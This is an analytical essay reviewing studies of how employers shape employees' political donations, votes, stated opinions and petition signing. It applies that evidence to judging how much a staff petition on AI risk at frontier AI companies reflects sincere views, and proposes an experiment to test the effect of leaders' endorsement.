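Some managers keep records of whether their employees vote. In 2010 a regional president of Harrah's, the casino company, sent supervisors in Las Vegas a spreadsheet listing each employee. The supervisors were to ask each one whether they had voted and, if not, why. The spreadsheet contained no threat, but an employee who saw her supervisor filling it in might reasonably have wondered what it was for.

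### When requests from employers work best

In *American Employers as Political Machines*, Hertel-Fernandez (2017) found that employees whose employers had made political requests were much more likely to report taking part in politics around the 2014 election. The requests were roughly as effective as those from unions and political parties. They were most effective when employers warned of job losses and when employers could monitor what employees did.

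The comparison with unions suggests that fear is only part of the explanation. A union cannot cut a worker's pay or fire him, yet union requests were about as effective. In the 2015 telephone survey, 54 percent of workers who had heard from a union said it had changed something they did or thought, compared with 47 percent for employers. That difference could easily be chance, because the union group had only 75 people. The gap in contacting legislators, 34 percent for unions and 15 percent for employers, is less likely to be chance. Evidently people will act on a request from an organisation they trust, and some employees trust their employer.

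The main weakness of the survey results is that companies chose whom to contact. They may pick employees who are already politically active or already agree with them, and active employees are more likely to notice and remember a message. Either tendency would make the messages look more effective than they are. The finding on monitoring has a similar problem if it rests on what employees believed their managers could see. Someone who wrote to Congress through the company's website may have realised only afterwards that the company keeps a record.

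An experiment avoids the first problem because the researcher decides who reads what. In one described in Hertel-Fernandez's book, messages that employees thought came from an employer shifted their views on policy and made them more likely to contact Congress. Those most worried about losing their jobs responded most. He also found that real messages from employers changed people's attitudes and behaviour but not their basic knowledge of politics. If employers persuaded people mainly by informing them, that knowledge might have increased a little, though a test of general political knowledge could miss what someone had learned about one bill.

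Alaska provides some evidence from actual votes. In 2014 its voters decided whether to repeal tax cuts for oil producers. The oil companies campaigned among their own workers, warned of layoffs and urged everyone to vote early. ConocoPhillips used a "safety stand-down", a type of meeting normally held after a serious accident, to argue against repeal. A construction worker told a reporter that people feared being blackballed if they spoke up. Early voters favoured the tax cuts more than election-day voters did, by 0.4 percentage points in the districts with the fewest oil and mining jobs and by 4.7 points in the districts with the most.

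This is consistent with the campaign having worked, but oil workers also had their own reasons to want low taxes on oil companies, and Hertel-Fernandez allows that they may have been more likely to vote early anyway. Fear may explain why workers kept quiet in the meeting, but it explains their votes less well because the ballot was secret. Those who voted with their employers had probably been persuaded or had agreed all along.

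Employers can now easily see which employees opened an email about politics, clicked through to the website and sent the suggested letter. One manager told Hertel-Fernandez that his firm kept track of its "champions", the employees who responded most often, and invited them to become political ambassadors for the company.

Managers can monitor a public petition with even less effort, because they can search the list for a name. The option to sign *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously limited such monitoring, though most signers gave their names. An employee who wanted credit from management would have reason to sign by name, but so would one who wanted readers to take her seriously.

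### Asking about pressure without exposing anyone

Hertel-Fernandez asked his questions directly, but employees who fear their employer may not answer truthfully, even to a stranger on the telephone. Researchers who expect this can instead use a list experiment, which estimates how common something is without revealing any one person's answer.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of a company's employees have been pressed by a manager to vote a certain way. She randomly splits 1,000 of them into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements: "I worked from home last week," "I ate lunch with a colleague yesterday," "I changed desks this year," and "I took a day off last month." The second group sees the same four and a fifth: "A manager has pressed me to vote a certain way." Each person in both groups reports only how many of the statements are true.

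If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.1, the extra 0.2 must come from the fifth statement, because the groups were otherwise alike. This means about 20 percent of employees have been pressed. Someone in the second group who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether they were pressed, since any two of the five statements could be true. If only 8 percent say yes when asked directly, an estimated 12 percent of employees hide it.

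The list experiment has two weaknesses. Anyone for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive one is true of them, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The estimates are also imprecise. If answers typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the estimate of 20 percent has a margin of error of 12 points either way, compared with about 2.5 points for a direct question to the same 1,000 people. In a company with only 200 researchers, the list experiment's margin would be about 28 points, which is too wide to be useful.

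Respondents' fear of answering is a larger concern in Russia, where managers may be acting for the government. Timothy Frye, Ora John Reuter and David Szakonyi surveyed Russian employers and workers around the 2011 parliamentary elections for *Political Machines at Work* (2014). Twenty-four percent of firms and 25 percent of employees reported political activity or influence in the workplace. Firms were more likely to mobilize their workers if they depended on the state, and more likely to target workers who depended heavily on them.

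The Russian share of employees matches the American one, but the employers had different aims. American companies mostly wanted lower taxes and lighter regulation, while Russian firms were helping the ruling party win, and a manager who refused could expect trouble from the authorities. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi have since extended their research to several countries in *Workplace Politics: How Politicians and Employers Subvert Elections* (2025). Like Hertel-Fernandez, they found that workers' dependence on their employer mattered. Dependent workers in Russia were more likely to be approached, and American workers who feared for their jobs were more likely to go along.

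### How far AI researchers resemble these workers

Most AI researchers depend much less on their employer than a Russian factory worker or an American on an hourly wage does, because rival companies compete to hire them. In the 2016 American survey, nearly half of the poorest quarter of employees either feared political retaliation at work or said it had happened there, and the share fell steadily to 26 percent in the richest quarter. Employees with other job options also speak more freely. In the 2019 survey, Hertel-Fernandez found that 28 percent of those who could find a comparable job discussed politics with colleagues at least weekly, compared with 16 percent of those who would find it very difficult.

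These patterns suggest that fear influences AI researchers less than it influences the average employee. But a quarter of well-off employees is still a lot of people, and an AI company employs many people besides star researchers. A recruiter may be easy to replace, and a junior engineer may need the job to keep a visa. Even a researcher with outside offers depends on her managers for computing power, interesting projects and a say in what the company builds.

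A researcher who leaves before all her shares have vested, or become hers to keep, may give up more money than most people earn in a career, so she is more dependent on her employer than her job offers suggest. Shares also give her a reason other than fear to agree with management. DuPont, the chemical manufacturer, appealed to this interest when it told its staff that policies affecting its profits affected all its shareholders, including employees.

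*Pacing the Frontier* could help or harm a frontier company's financial interests. An international system for slowing AI development might well reduce the company's value, but rules that held back smaller rivals could raise it.

The July statement also differs from nearly all the American cases in that employees appear to have started it. Hertel-Fernandez studied campaigns that managers designed and then took to their workers. His results would apply more directly if managers turned out to have promoted the statement inside the companies before its release.

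## Records of what employees give after their chief executive takes a side

Surveys about employers' influence depend on employees' memory and candour, but campaign donations leave a public record. Candidates for American federal office must report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200, and the Federal Election Commission puts the reports online. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2020) used these records and found that candidates whom a chief executive supports receive three times as much from the company's employees as other candidates do.

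Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang's draft of October 2017 covers 2,181 American companies from the S&P 1,500, a broad stock market index, over the eight two-year election cycles from 1999 to 2014. For each company, candidate and cycle, the researchers added up what the employees gave and noted whether the chief executive had given to the same candidate. On average, a candidate received about $700 from the employees if the chief executive had not given, and about $2,100 if he had. The gap was almost the same, at $1,468, after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies and between candidates.

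The gap is probably larger than it looks, because the researchers left out any candidate who had never received a donation from anyone at the company. The candidates without the chief executive's backing therefore mostly had some support among employees already. The donors were wealthier and more senior than the average employee. Executives and lawyers were the most common, followed by engineers, but the researchers found the same pattern among managers and non-managers.

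In the 2012 presidential election, employees' donations went mostly to the candidate their chief executive supported. In the sample, 175 chief executives gave only to Mitt Romney and 23 gave only to Barack Obama. Employees of the Romney supporters gave Romney 63 percent of their donations to the two candidates, while employees of the Obama supporters gave Obama 78 percent.

### Shared party and shared state

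A chief executive and his staff can support the same politician without influencing each other. An oil company's engineers, for example, have their own reasons to want a senator who favours drilling. Babenko and colleagues ran several tests to rule out such shared interests, some more convincing than others.

In one test, researchers compared each employee's gifts with that employee's own average, a method called employee fixed effects. The average gift to a candidate, counting gifts of zero, was $11, and it rose by $57 if the chief executive supported that candidate. The researchers conclude that employees' stable political preferences cannot explain the pattern, but the test doesn't establish this. It removes differences in how generous employees are, but not their preference for one party. For example, an engineer who always gives to Republicans and works for a chief executive who does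 the same will give his candidates more than her own average, even if she has no idea whom he supports.

Geography is also a bigger problem than Babenko and colleagues acknowledge. Employees who lived outside the chief executive's state supplied almost three quarters of the money employees gave. They gave his candidates only $271 more than other candidates, compared with $1,468 for employees as a whole. His candidates received one and a half times as much as others from these employees, rather than three times as much. Babenko and colleagues stress that the pattern survives, but most of the gap disappears, perhaps because people in Ohio tend to give to Ohio politicians whatever their boss does. Staff near head office may also be the ones who meet the chief executive and get invited to his fundraisers.

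### When the chief executive changes

Stronger evidence comes from 1,023 changes of chief executive. Only 16 percent of the candidates that new chief executives gave to had also received money from their predecessors. If employees were only following their own preferences, a new chief executive should make little difference to their giving.

The table shows how much more employees gave to each chief executive's candidates than to candidates whom neither supported.

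| Sample | Old chief executive's candidates, before | Old chief executive's candidates, after | New chief executive's candidates, before | New chief executive's candidates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,023 changes | $911 | $509 | $330 | $1,663 |
| 302 changes through death or departure at 65 or older | $870 | $573 | $516 | $1,735 |
| All changes, only employees who gave both before and after | $487 | $302 | $213 | $1,110 |

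A board might replace its chief executive because the company's politics have shifted, so the new chief executive could be a result of the shift rather than its cause. The researchers therefore looked separately at 302 chief executives who died or left at 65 or older, since politics is unlikely to have driven those departures. Only 14 of them died, and the researchers assumed that the rest had retired. The results were similar. The researchers also checked that gifts to the two sets of candidates had moved in parallel before the change, because if employees had already been drifting towards the new chief executive's candidates, the later rise might have continued that drift.

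These checks have two limits. First, a death explains why the old chief executive left but not why the board chose the new one. Second, staff already gave $330 more to the new chief executive's candidates than to others before he took over, so a fifth of the eventual $1,663 difference predated his leadership. Where the old chief executive had died or retired, the share was nearly a third. Some of the new chief executives may already have been influential at the company, but it is at least as likely that boards choose people whose politics suit the staff.

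The other gap is that politicians become more or less important to a company over time. Suppose a senator joins the committee that oversees drug prices just after a pharmaceutical company changes its chief executive. The new chief executive and the company's chemists may both start giving to her because of her new post, and their earlier gifts would show no sign of it. The draft gives some reason to take this seriously, because candidates the chief executive supported had an advantage of about $2,300 among employees if they sat on a committee with power over the company's industry, and about $1,300 if they did not.

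When the new chief executive replaced one who had given to nobody, about 70 percent of the change in employees' giving came from those who had previously given to both parties. The rest came from employees who had given only to the new chief executive's party. Those who had given only to the opposing party did not start supporting his candidates, and there is no sign that they gave less to others. If AI staff behave similarly, endorsing a risk statement will mostly sway people without a settled view, and an engineer who thinks warnings about automated research are nonsense will still not sign it.

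### Direct appeals and the case of Murray Energy

Donating to a candidate is a fairly quiet way for a chief executive to take a side. Some companies also urge their staff to support particular candidates, and must report the cost if it exceeds $2,000 per election. At companies that reported such spending, the extra money employees gave to the chief executive's candidates was about five times as large as elsewhere. But these companies supplied only about 1 percent of the observations, and the margin of error runs from one and a half to nine times.

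The researchers argue that this finding counts against the idea that chief executives copy their staff, because copying would not be stronger at companies that campaign. But companies probably campaign most when an election matters most to them, and it may then matter more to their employees too. In a summary of the published article, Fedaseyeu, Babenko and Zhang report that where chief executives campaigned openly, individual employees gave six to seven times more to the chief executives' candidates. That figure compares donations to different candidates, whereas the fivefold figure compares chief executives' apparent influence at different companies.

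The draft's most vivid case is Murray Energy, a coal company whose chief executive, Robert Murray, was a major Republican donor. On 29 September 2011 he hosted a fundraiser for Rick Perry, who was seeking the Republican presidential nomination, and sent a letter asking for support. No Murray employee had given to Perry before, but immediately afterwards they gave him almost $100,000. In May 2012 Murray hosted a fundraiser for Mitt Romney. Of the money employees gave to the two candidates, 95.5 percent arrived within a week of Murray's appeals.

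Babenko and colleagues do not think the employees were already planning to give and just waited for the event, because a supporter who waits risks seeing the candidate drop out first. They also found no similar spikes in gifts to candidates whom Murray did not support. But a fundraiser collects money on a particular day, so a spike is to be expected even from willing donors. Most signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* also arrived at once, before either company had endorsed it. A burst of support is good evidence that somebody asked for it, and at Murray Energy the chief executive did.

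It is less clear whether Murray only encouraged his employees to give or coerced them. A former foreman sued in 2014, saying the company had fired her for not giving to Murray's preferred candidates. The FEC's commissioners split three to three on whether to investigate Murray, so the agency did not. Babenko and colleagues say the timing of the gifts cannot show whether employees gave because they were afraid or because Murray persuaded them.

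### Who joins, who leaves and who gets promoted

Some agreement between staff and management arises because like-minded people join and others leave. Among employees who had donated both before and after a change of chief executive, the shifts in giving were about a third smaller than among all employees. Part of that difference probably came from people joining and leaving. The rest came from existing staff who started or stopped donating.

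The published article also found that employees who donated to candidates at odds with their chief executive's politics were more likely to leave the company. Fedaseyeu and colleagues could not tell whether they resigned or were fired. If they resigned, those who stayed may sincerely agree with management. If the company fired them, their former colleagues have a reason to hide their views.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that employers' hiring choices account for much of the political match between owners and workers. In *Politics at Work*, an economics paper that shares its title with Hertel-Fernandez's book, Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso (2024) combined employment records from 2002 to 2019 with lists of party members. A worker who belonged to a party was 48 to 72 percent more likely, depending on the year, to work for an owner from the same party than for an owner from a different one.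 When an owner switched parties, the company abruptly began hiring more members of the new party and fewer of the old. Job tips shared among politically like-minded friends would not easily explain that change, since the owner's friends had presumably not all changed overnight.

Colonnelli and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 150 business owners rated invented résumés. Some résumés hinted at the applicant's party, for example by mentioning volunteer work for a campaign. The owners took the task seriously because their ratings determined which real applicants the researchers would later send them. They rated applicants from their own party higher. In a separate survey, 29 percent of owners said they considered applicants' politics.

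Managers from the owner's party earned 3.8 percent more than colleagues who belonged to no party, and workers from other parties earned less and received fewer promotions. The higher pay is evidence against the idea that workers seek out like-minded owners, since people who valued such a workplace should accept lower pay to work there. The findings show that an employer can penalise dissent without threatening anyone, although Brazilian party membership is a much stronger commitment than an opinion about AI research, and most of the owners ran companies very different from a frontier AI company.

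Among senior American managers, sorting seems to matter less. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization?*, tracked executives' political donations at 823 companies. Strongly partisan chief executives were no more likely than others to appoint executives who shared their politics. Executives' donations gradually moved towards their chief executive's, but the shift was detectable only after they had worked together for several years. Hudson warns that the executives may have changed what they expressed in public without changing what they believed.

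Employees can also influence the positions their companies take. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, collected 9,917 public positions that large American companies took on issues such as climate change and abortion between 2008 and 2025. Companies with more Democrats among their employees, executives or directors took more liberal positions. But most of these relationships weakened when the researchers looked at changes within a company over time. The link with directors' politics was the most robust, which suggests that leaders' views matter more than employees' do. Conway and colleagues also cite Babenko and colleagues, along with Jan Stuckatz's (2022) study of how employees' donations change with their workplace, as evidence that companies influence what their workers give.

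Sorting and influence have different implications for a staff petition. If people who worry about AI choose to work at Anthropic, their signatures are independent, because they would have signed under any management. Outsiders can treat each signature as sincere. But the proportion who sign is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, because the company would attract an unusually large share of worried people.

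### A comparison with unions

Unions also take political sides at work, though they cannot fire anyone. In *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?*, Matzat and Schmeißer (2023) studied 6,063 unionisation votes at American workplaces. They compared donations from workplaces where the union won with those from workplaces where it lost, over the six years before and after the vote. Political committees run by these unions gave 94 percent of their money to Democrats.

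After a union won a workplace election, the balance of workers' donations shifted towards Democrats by 12 percentage points compared with workplaces where the union had lost. Managers' donations shifted by 20 points, even though managers cannot join the union and usually oppose it. Before the votes, donations at the two kinds of workplace had moved in parallel. The shift among managers also appeared in elections decided by no more than five points, where the two kinds of workplace should be most alike.

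Individual donors who worked at the same place before and after the vote moved to the left themselves, so sorting does not explain much of the shift. Fear is also a poor explanation, at least for the managers. Matzat and Schmeißer suggest that regular negotiations helped managers understand the workers' side. Union campaigning probably contributed too, since the shift was smaller in states where workers can refuse to pay union fees, which leaves unions with less money for politics.

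Donations across the whole workforce changed most towards the end of the six years. This slow change looks more like persuasion than like the week of giving at Murray Energy. If companies also persuade their staff gradually, the July endorsement may have influenced Anthropic's employees less than everything their leaders had already said about AI risk.

### Information, loyalty or fear

An employee may give to her chief executive's candidate because she thinks the executive knows which politicians would be good for the company, because she likes the executive and wants to help, or because she worries about what happens to people who don't give. In each case, the donation looks the same in the FEC's records, and Babenko and colleagues say that their evidence can neither rule out coercion nor prove it.

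They lean towards information as the explanation, because employees who had given to both parties changed their giving most and had the most use for guidance. That is a reasonable guess, but supporting the boss's candidate also requires the least dishonesty from these employees, in Kuran's terms, because their private views are close to either side. Loyalty would produce the same result. Committed opponents did not switch, which counts somewhat against widespread fear, since they would have had the most to gain from a show of support.

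The draft also examined voter turnout, using a survey of 5,677 employees at 12 companies. Where the chief executive had given to a local candidate, employees were 12.6 percentage points more likely to say they had voted in 2000. Nearly all of the difference came from people without a college degree, and among graduates it was about 3 points. Less educated employees may have relied more on the company for information or had more to lose if it did badly. The researchers accept both explanations and do not claim that the donations caused the voting. If the pattern carries over to AI companies, it suggests that highly educated researchers would respond less than other staff.

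The draft also covers 398 households whose members had at some point given to rival candidates. In election cycles when their chief executives supported candidates from opposing parties, 31 percent of the households did the same, compared with 10 percent in other cycles. Since people who live together usually have much the same neighbours and standard of living, this suggests that the workplace influenced their giving. It does not show why, since two people in the same household may have different financial interests if they work in different industries.

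The abstract of the 2017 draft includes the household and turnout findings, but the published abstract mentions neither. The published abstract keeps the threefold difference and the evidence from changes of chief executive. It also reports that companies' share prices did better when the chief executive's candidates won than when the employees' candidates won. Employees who follow their chief executive may therefore be helping shareholders more than themselves. Staff at AI companies often own shares, which makes it harder to separate their interests as employees from their interests as shareholders.

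### How far donations resemble signatures

A chief executive can see a reported donation as easily as a named signature, since anyone can search the FEC's records by employer. But donating takes money (the legal limit in 2014 was $2,600 per candidate per election), whereas signing risks at most some reputation. Employees who would not spend $500 to please their chief executive might well sign a statement for him, so an endorsement could draw in more half-hearted people than a donation appeal does.

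The threefold figure cannot be applied directly to signatures because it measures dollars. Dollars can triple because three times as many people give or because the same people give three times as much. A petition counts each person once, so it would show only the first kind of increase. The figure also comes from employees who were already active in politics, and Babenko and colleagues did not observe what those employees privately believed.

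Donors can also hide more completely than signers. An employee who supports the candidate her chief executive dislikes can give $150 and never appear in the records, or leave her employer's name off the form. About 14 percent of the recorded donations named no employer. The researchers calculated that even if all of these came from employees avoiding the boss's candidates, their main estimate would fall by only about a fifth. They could not do the same for the small gifts. An employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously still counted toward the total and appeared beside her company's name.

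## Experiments on signing and on public statements

Donation records show what employees did after their chief executive took a side, but not what they would have done if the chief executive had taken the other side. Experiments can get closer to answering that by randomly assigning who watches a colleague sign, who answers under their own name, or who hears the employer's opinion. However, the participants are usually students or online workers, who have little at stake.

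### Watching somebody else sign first

Psychologists began experimenting with petitions in the 1950s. Robert Blake, Jane Mouton and their colleague Hain published *Social Forces in Petition-Signing* in 1956, and Blake and Mouton returned to the topic with Harry Helson two years later. In these experiments, an assistant posing as another person who had been approached either signed a petition or refused while the subject watched. The experimenter then asked the subject to sign.

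Himelstein and Moore (1963), in *Racial Attitudes and the Action of Negro- and White-Background Figures*, used the same method with students in a laboratory. Half of the subjects watched a Black student and half watched a white student. Both students were assistants who signed or refused in a prearranged order. The subjects' attitudes towards Black people did not seem to matter much. In general, the situation mattered more than the subjects' personal characteristics.

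In these old studies, the influence came from a fellow student, and the researchers measured actual signing. That makes the studies closer to a staff petition than most later work, but students in a laboratory have probably never thought about the petition before and lose nothing whether they sign or not. An AI researcher who has argued about automated research for years should be harder to influence. The method also can't distinguish a subject who takes the other student's signature as a sign that the petition is sensible from one who would feel awkward refusing.

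In the experiment, the assistants could refuse as visibly as they could sign, while a list such as *Pacing the Frontier* shows only the people who signed. In July, employees could see that Jakub Pachocki had signed, but not which respected colleagues had read the text and declined.

People also sign petitions for reasons that have little to do with supporting the cause. In 1968 George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama, needed voters' signatures to get on the presidential ballot in most states. *Petition-Signing in the 1968 Election* reports that Wallace came second to Richard Nixon even among people who had signed his petition. A Nixon voter could sign it sincerely, because signing meant agreeing only that Wallace should be allowed to run. Signing the July statement requires a similarly small commitment.

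### Answers in private and in public

A newer experiment measures how much information a reader loses when people know that others will see their answers. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) asked about 320 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to rate their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 10. Ten statements covered subjects that students there considered sensitive, such as reparations for slavery, trigger warnings and compulsory training on sexual harassment. The other five covered subjects like school uniforms, on which neither answer would be embarrassing.

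Half of the students, chosen at random, read that about 200 other students would see only the overall results and that their answers were "completely anonymous". The other half read that those 200 students would see their individual answers. They also read that they did not need to type in their names, because the laboratory already had them. Braghieri removed the names before sharing anything, but the students had reason to doubt that he would.

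Students in the public group gave answers closer to what was acceptable on campus. The shift on the sensitive statements was 0.24 standard deviations, or about half a point on the scale. That is a quarter of the distance between the average liberal student and the average moderate or conservative one. Answers to the harmless statements did not shift in this way. When Braghieri asked whether students may disrupt a controversial speaker's talk, about 30 percent of the private group and 40 percent of the public group said yes. Answers containing the phrase "freedom of speech" were five times more likely to come from the private group.

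Moderates and conservatives accounted for most of the shift, since liberals already held the acceptable views. As a result, the gap between the two camps was a third smaller in public than in private. If something similar happens at a company whose leaders have taken a position, the staff will look more united than they are.

A shift in the answers does not by itself make them less informative. If every student added two points in public, a reader who knew this could subtract two and recover everyone's real opinion. The answers become less informative when students differ in how much they care about appearances. If some add two points and others add none, an 8 could come from a student who privately believes 8 or from one who believes 6. Braghieri calls this scrambling, and found that it caused most of the loss of information in his data. The rest came from students with different opinions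 giving the same safe answer.

To measure the loss, Braghieri used three benchmarks that reflected students' real opinions and that the experiment had not affected. Before splitting the students into groups, he asked about their politics and how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a women's organisation that helps victims of sexual harassment. About two weeks afterwards, he invited all of them to support an anonymous petition for compulsory harassment training, and sent the result to the university's chancellor.

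He then calculated the mutual information between the answers and each benchmark, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. It was 25 to 50 percent lower for public answers than for private ones. For example, a student's opinion of harassment training was less predictive of whether they would support the petition for it when the opinion was given publicly. Braghieri had not planned this calculation in advance, but his planned analyses gave similar results.

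Mutual information and the likelihood ratio of a signature can move in opposite directions. In the hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 300 of them worried, knowing who signed would remove 3.5 percent of an outsider's uncertainty about who is worried if there were no endorsement. An endorsement that drew in worried and unworried employees alike would raise this to 4.7 percent, because four times as many people would sign, even though each signature would be much weaker evidence. An endorsement that only removed fear would raise it to 16 percent. Braghieri's students all had to answer, so his experiment could not measure how many extra people an endorsement would bring to a petition.

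Braghieri later repeated the experiment at Santa Barbara and, in 2023, with 828 students in San Diego. In that third round, students in the public group now saw their own first and last names on the screen, according to its registration, *PC 3* (Braghieri, 2023). Across all three rounds, with 1,699 students, the shift was about 0.13 standard deviations, according to Braghieri's appendix to the final article. That is roughly half the original estimate and only just distinguishable from chance.

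The finding that public statements are less informative than private ones held up better. When one Democrat and one other student were picked at random in San Diego, their private answers could be used to identify the Democrat 82 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for their public answers. Private opinions about transgender athletes correctly predicted which of two students had given money to a group supporting those athletes 83 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for public opinions. The published article, Braghieri (2024), therefore keeps this conclusion. *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Bocconi University (Orlando), puts the loss of information at 30 to 50 percent.

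The observers were other students, and the experiment measured stated opinions. A manager has more power over an employee than one student has over another, which suggests a larger effect at work. But Braghieri deliberately chose subjects on which one answer was socially risky. At most AI companies, an engineer who thinks automated research is years away can say so without anyone thinking worse of her character.

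### Whether readers allow for the pressure

An official who understood the pressure on staff could correct for some of it. In Braghieri's draft, a second group of students saw the public answers and earned more for guessing the private ones accurately. They guessed the averages fairly well but were wrong about who had shifted. Most did not identify political ideology as the main factor, and many expected white and male students to shift most, which the data did not support. They also treated agreement with some statements as much stronger evidence of a student's politics than it was. Orlando writes that in the final version of the study, students tended to take their peers' public statements as authentic unless the researcher drew attention to social image.

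These readers were judging people on their own campus. A congressional staffer knows far less about what it is like to disagree with a research lead at OpenAI, and might correct too little or too much.

Some evidence points the other way. *Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* describes two experiments with online discussions in which observers tried to work out what potential speakers privately thought. Observers did best when the social rewards and penalties were strongest, contrary to what the researchers expected, and were relatively good at allowing for self-censorship and for people saying what sounds acceptable. Pressure may be easier to correct for when everyone can see it. If so, a chief executive who publicly backs a petition misleads readers less than one who lets it be known internally that he wants it to succeed.

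### Learning that a view is common

People may speak more freely once they learn that others agree with them. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested this with 1,600 residents of the Pittsburgh area in 2018. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, and Hillary Clinton had won the county containing the city. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell half of the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had.

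The researchers then asked each participant to authorise a donation to an organisation strongly opposed to immigration. The donation would cost participants nothing, and those who agreed would receive an extra dollar. Some participants read that a website open to the other participants from their area would show only percentages. The rest read that it would show their individual decisions, with a hint that their names might appear too.

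| | Agreed in private | Agreed in public |
|---|---|---|
| Read that Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Read that Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

The election news affected people's decisions only when neighbours might find out, so it had apparently not changed anyone's opinion of immigration. Among people who had read that Clinton won, a third fewer accepted the donation in public than in private, while among those who had read that Trump won, the two rates were about the same. The Trump group also guessed that more local voters held anti-immigrant views, 50 percent on average against 43 percent in the Clinton group. Bursztyn and colleagues treat these guesses with caution because participants made them after deciding on the donation and might have been justifying their decisions.

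This resembles the case in which an endorsement only removes fear. Reading that Trump won brought public behaviour up to the private level. The further rise to 33 percent could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that people who disliked the organisation joined in to please their neighbours. Much of a staff petition's growth could happen in the same way. The running total on *Pacing the Frontier* gave employees similar information about how many others agreed, though a signature count is less neutral than an election result because the campaign produces it.

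Bursztyn and colleagues also studied how observers judge people who express such views. They told each of about 1,800 Democrats about a person who had donated to the organisation, and asked them to divide $2 between themselves and that person. The Democrats gave equally little to people who had donated privately and people who had donated publicly where Clinton won. They gave significantly more to people who had donated publicly where Trump won. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that these donors might have been trying to fit in with their neighbours, so their donations were weaker evidence of their real views.

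Together, the two experiments suggest that observers can discount publicly expressed views too heavily. The Democrats made allowance for pressure to conform, but such pressure had hardly affected the participants in Pittsburgh. Readers of an endorsed petition could make the same mistake if they assume that employees who agree with management must be signing partly for show. Alternatively, the Democrats may simply have been more forgiving of views they thought were normal where the donor lived.

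In these experiments, people were influenced by neighbours, who could not fire them. Employees who learn that their chief executive supports a petition learn something about how common the view is, but also what the person with power over their careers would like. Only the chief executive's preference gives employees who aren't worried about the risks much reason to sign.

Social pressure and information are also difficult to separate in practice. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, found that 10 percent of their treatment group changed their opinion in response to social pressure alone and another 10 percent in response to information alone. One third of the group changed their opinion because other people had delivered the information. An engineer who changes her mind after a respected colleague walks her through an evaluation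 would be in that last group, and she might not know whether the evaluation or the colleague had convinced her.

### When the employer takes a position

The experiments most similar to an endorsement measured workers' effort rather than signing. In *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021), Vanessa Burbano acted as an employer and varied whether workers learned the firm's position on a social or political issue. According to Columbia Business School, she recruited about 780 workers through the freelancing site Upwork and surveyed them about their own views. She could therefore compare workers who agreed with the firm with those who did not.

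Workers who disagreed with the firm translated 103 extra words on average, compared with 272 when the firm took no position, according to the careers website Ivy Exec. The quality of their work also fell, while workers who agreed did no more than usual. It made no difference whether the firm was for or against the issue.

Burbano's workers could show displeasure by skipping optional work, without telling anyone what they thought. On a petition, a missing name may be visible, so an employee who dislikes an endorsement could sign to stay in good standing and then put less effort into the job. Her finding is some evidence that hearing the employer's position does not persuade everyone who disagrees with it, but she did not test whether workers would have repeated that position in public. Her workers were also on short contracts and had less reason than a salaried researcher to worry about the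 firm's opinion of them.

Burbano was writing about company positions on issues outside a firm's main business. AI risk is part of a frontier AI company's main business, so its employees may think their leaders are entitled to take a position on it. The online appendix to her article describes three earlier versions of the experiment, two on Amazon Mechanical Turk and one on Upwork, which she left out of the main text on the advice of the journal's reviewers. The published estimate, a 62 percent drop in extra work, therefore comes from one of several versions and shouldn't be treated as a fixed value.

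Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel tested how public opinion responded to Apple chief executive Tim Cook's criticism of a religious freedom law in Indiana, which opponents feared would permit discrimination against gay people. Members of the public who first read about Cook's concern were less likely to support the law. The same concern had about as much effect when it was attributed to a politician, which suggests that people were responding more to the argument than to Cook himself. Cook did not know these respondents and had no power over them, so the experiment is evidence of how an endorsement persuades the public, and only indirectly of how it affects staff.

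In two survey experiments on chief executives' political statements, Bondi, Burbano and Dell'Acqua (*When (Not) to Talk Politics in Business*) distinguish announcing that the company takes no side from saying nothing. The distinction matters for designing such a test because employees who hear nothing may guess what their leaders think, and at Anthropic in July they could have guessed correctly. An explicit promise of neutrality leaves employees less to guess about, if they believe it.

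### An experiment that would test endorsement

Nobody appears to have randomly varied whether an employer endorses a petition by its own staff. The petition studies tested the influence of another student, while Burbano's work involved an employer but gave participants nothing to sign. An experiment could combine the two designs.

Suppose several AI companies let an outside research group run an experiment. A month before any petition, the group asks employees in confidence how worried they are about automated research, and stores the answers where the companies cannot see them. Some employees then write a petition, and management decides to endorse it. Before the endorsement becomes public, the group invites all staff to sign, mentioning the endorsement in a random half of the invitations. All the invitations are truthful, and the other half of the staff learn about the endorsement a few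 days later.

The group also varies who will see the signatures. Within each half, some employees can sign only by name, on a page their managers can read, and others can sign only anonymously, adding one to a total. This part of the design comes from Braghieri and from Bursztyn and colleagues, and it helps to show why an endorsement works:

- If the endorsement raises signing by name but not anonymous signing, people are responding to what managers can see. The earlier survey would show whether the new signers were worried staff who had been afraid or unworried staff who wanted credit.
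- If it raises both equally, employees have probably changed their minds or decided that their leaders know something they don't. A second confidential survey could check whether their level of worry had changed too.

Researchers could tell another group that the company takes no position. This would have to be true, so they would need to compare different companies or use a different petition.

Because the researchers would know who was worried, they could calculate the likelihood ratio of a signature with and without the endorsement. But a reliable estimate would require many people. In the hypothetical company, half of the staff would include 150 worried and 350 unworried employees. If 1 percent of the unworried sign without an endorsement, that is only three or four people, so a true ratio of 10 could easily come out as 3 or 30. Even if the endorsement cut the ratio from 10 to 3, an experiment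 with 1,000 employees would detect the change only about half the time. Dividing the staff again by anonymity would lower the chance of detection further.

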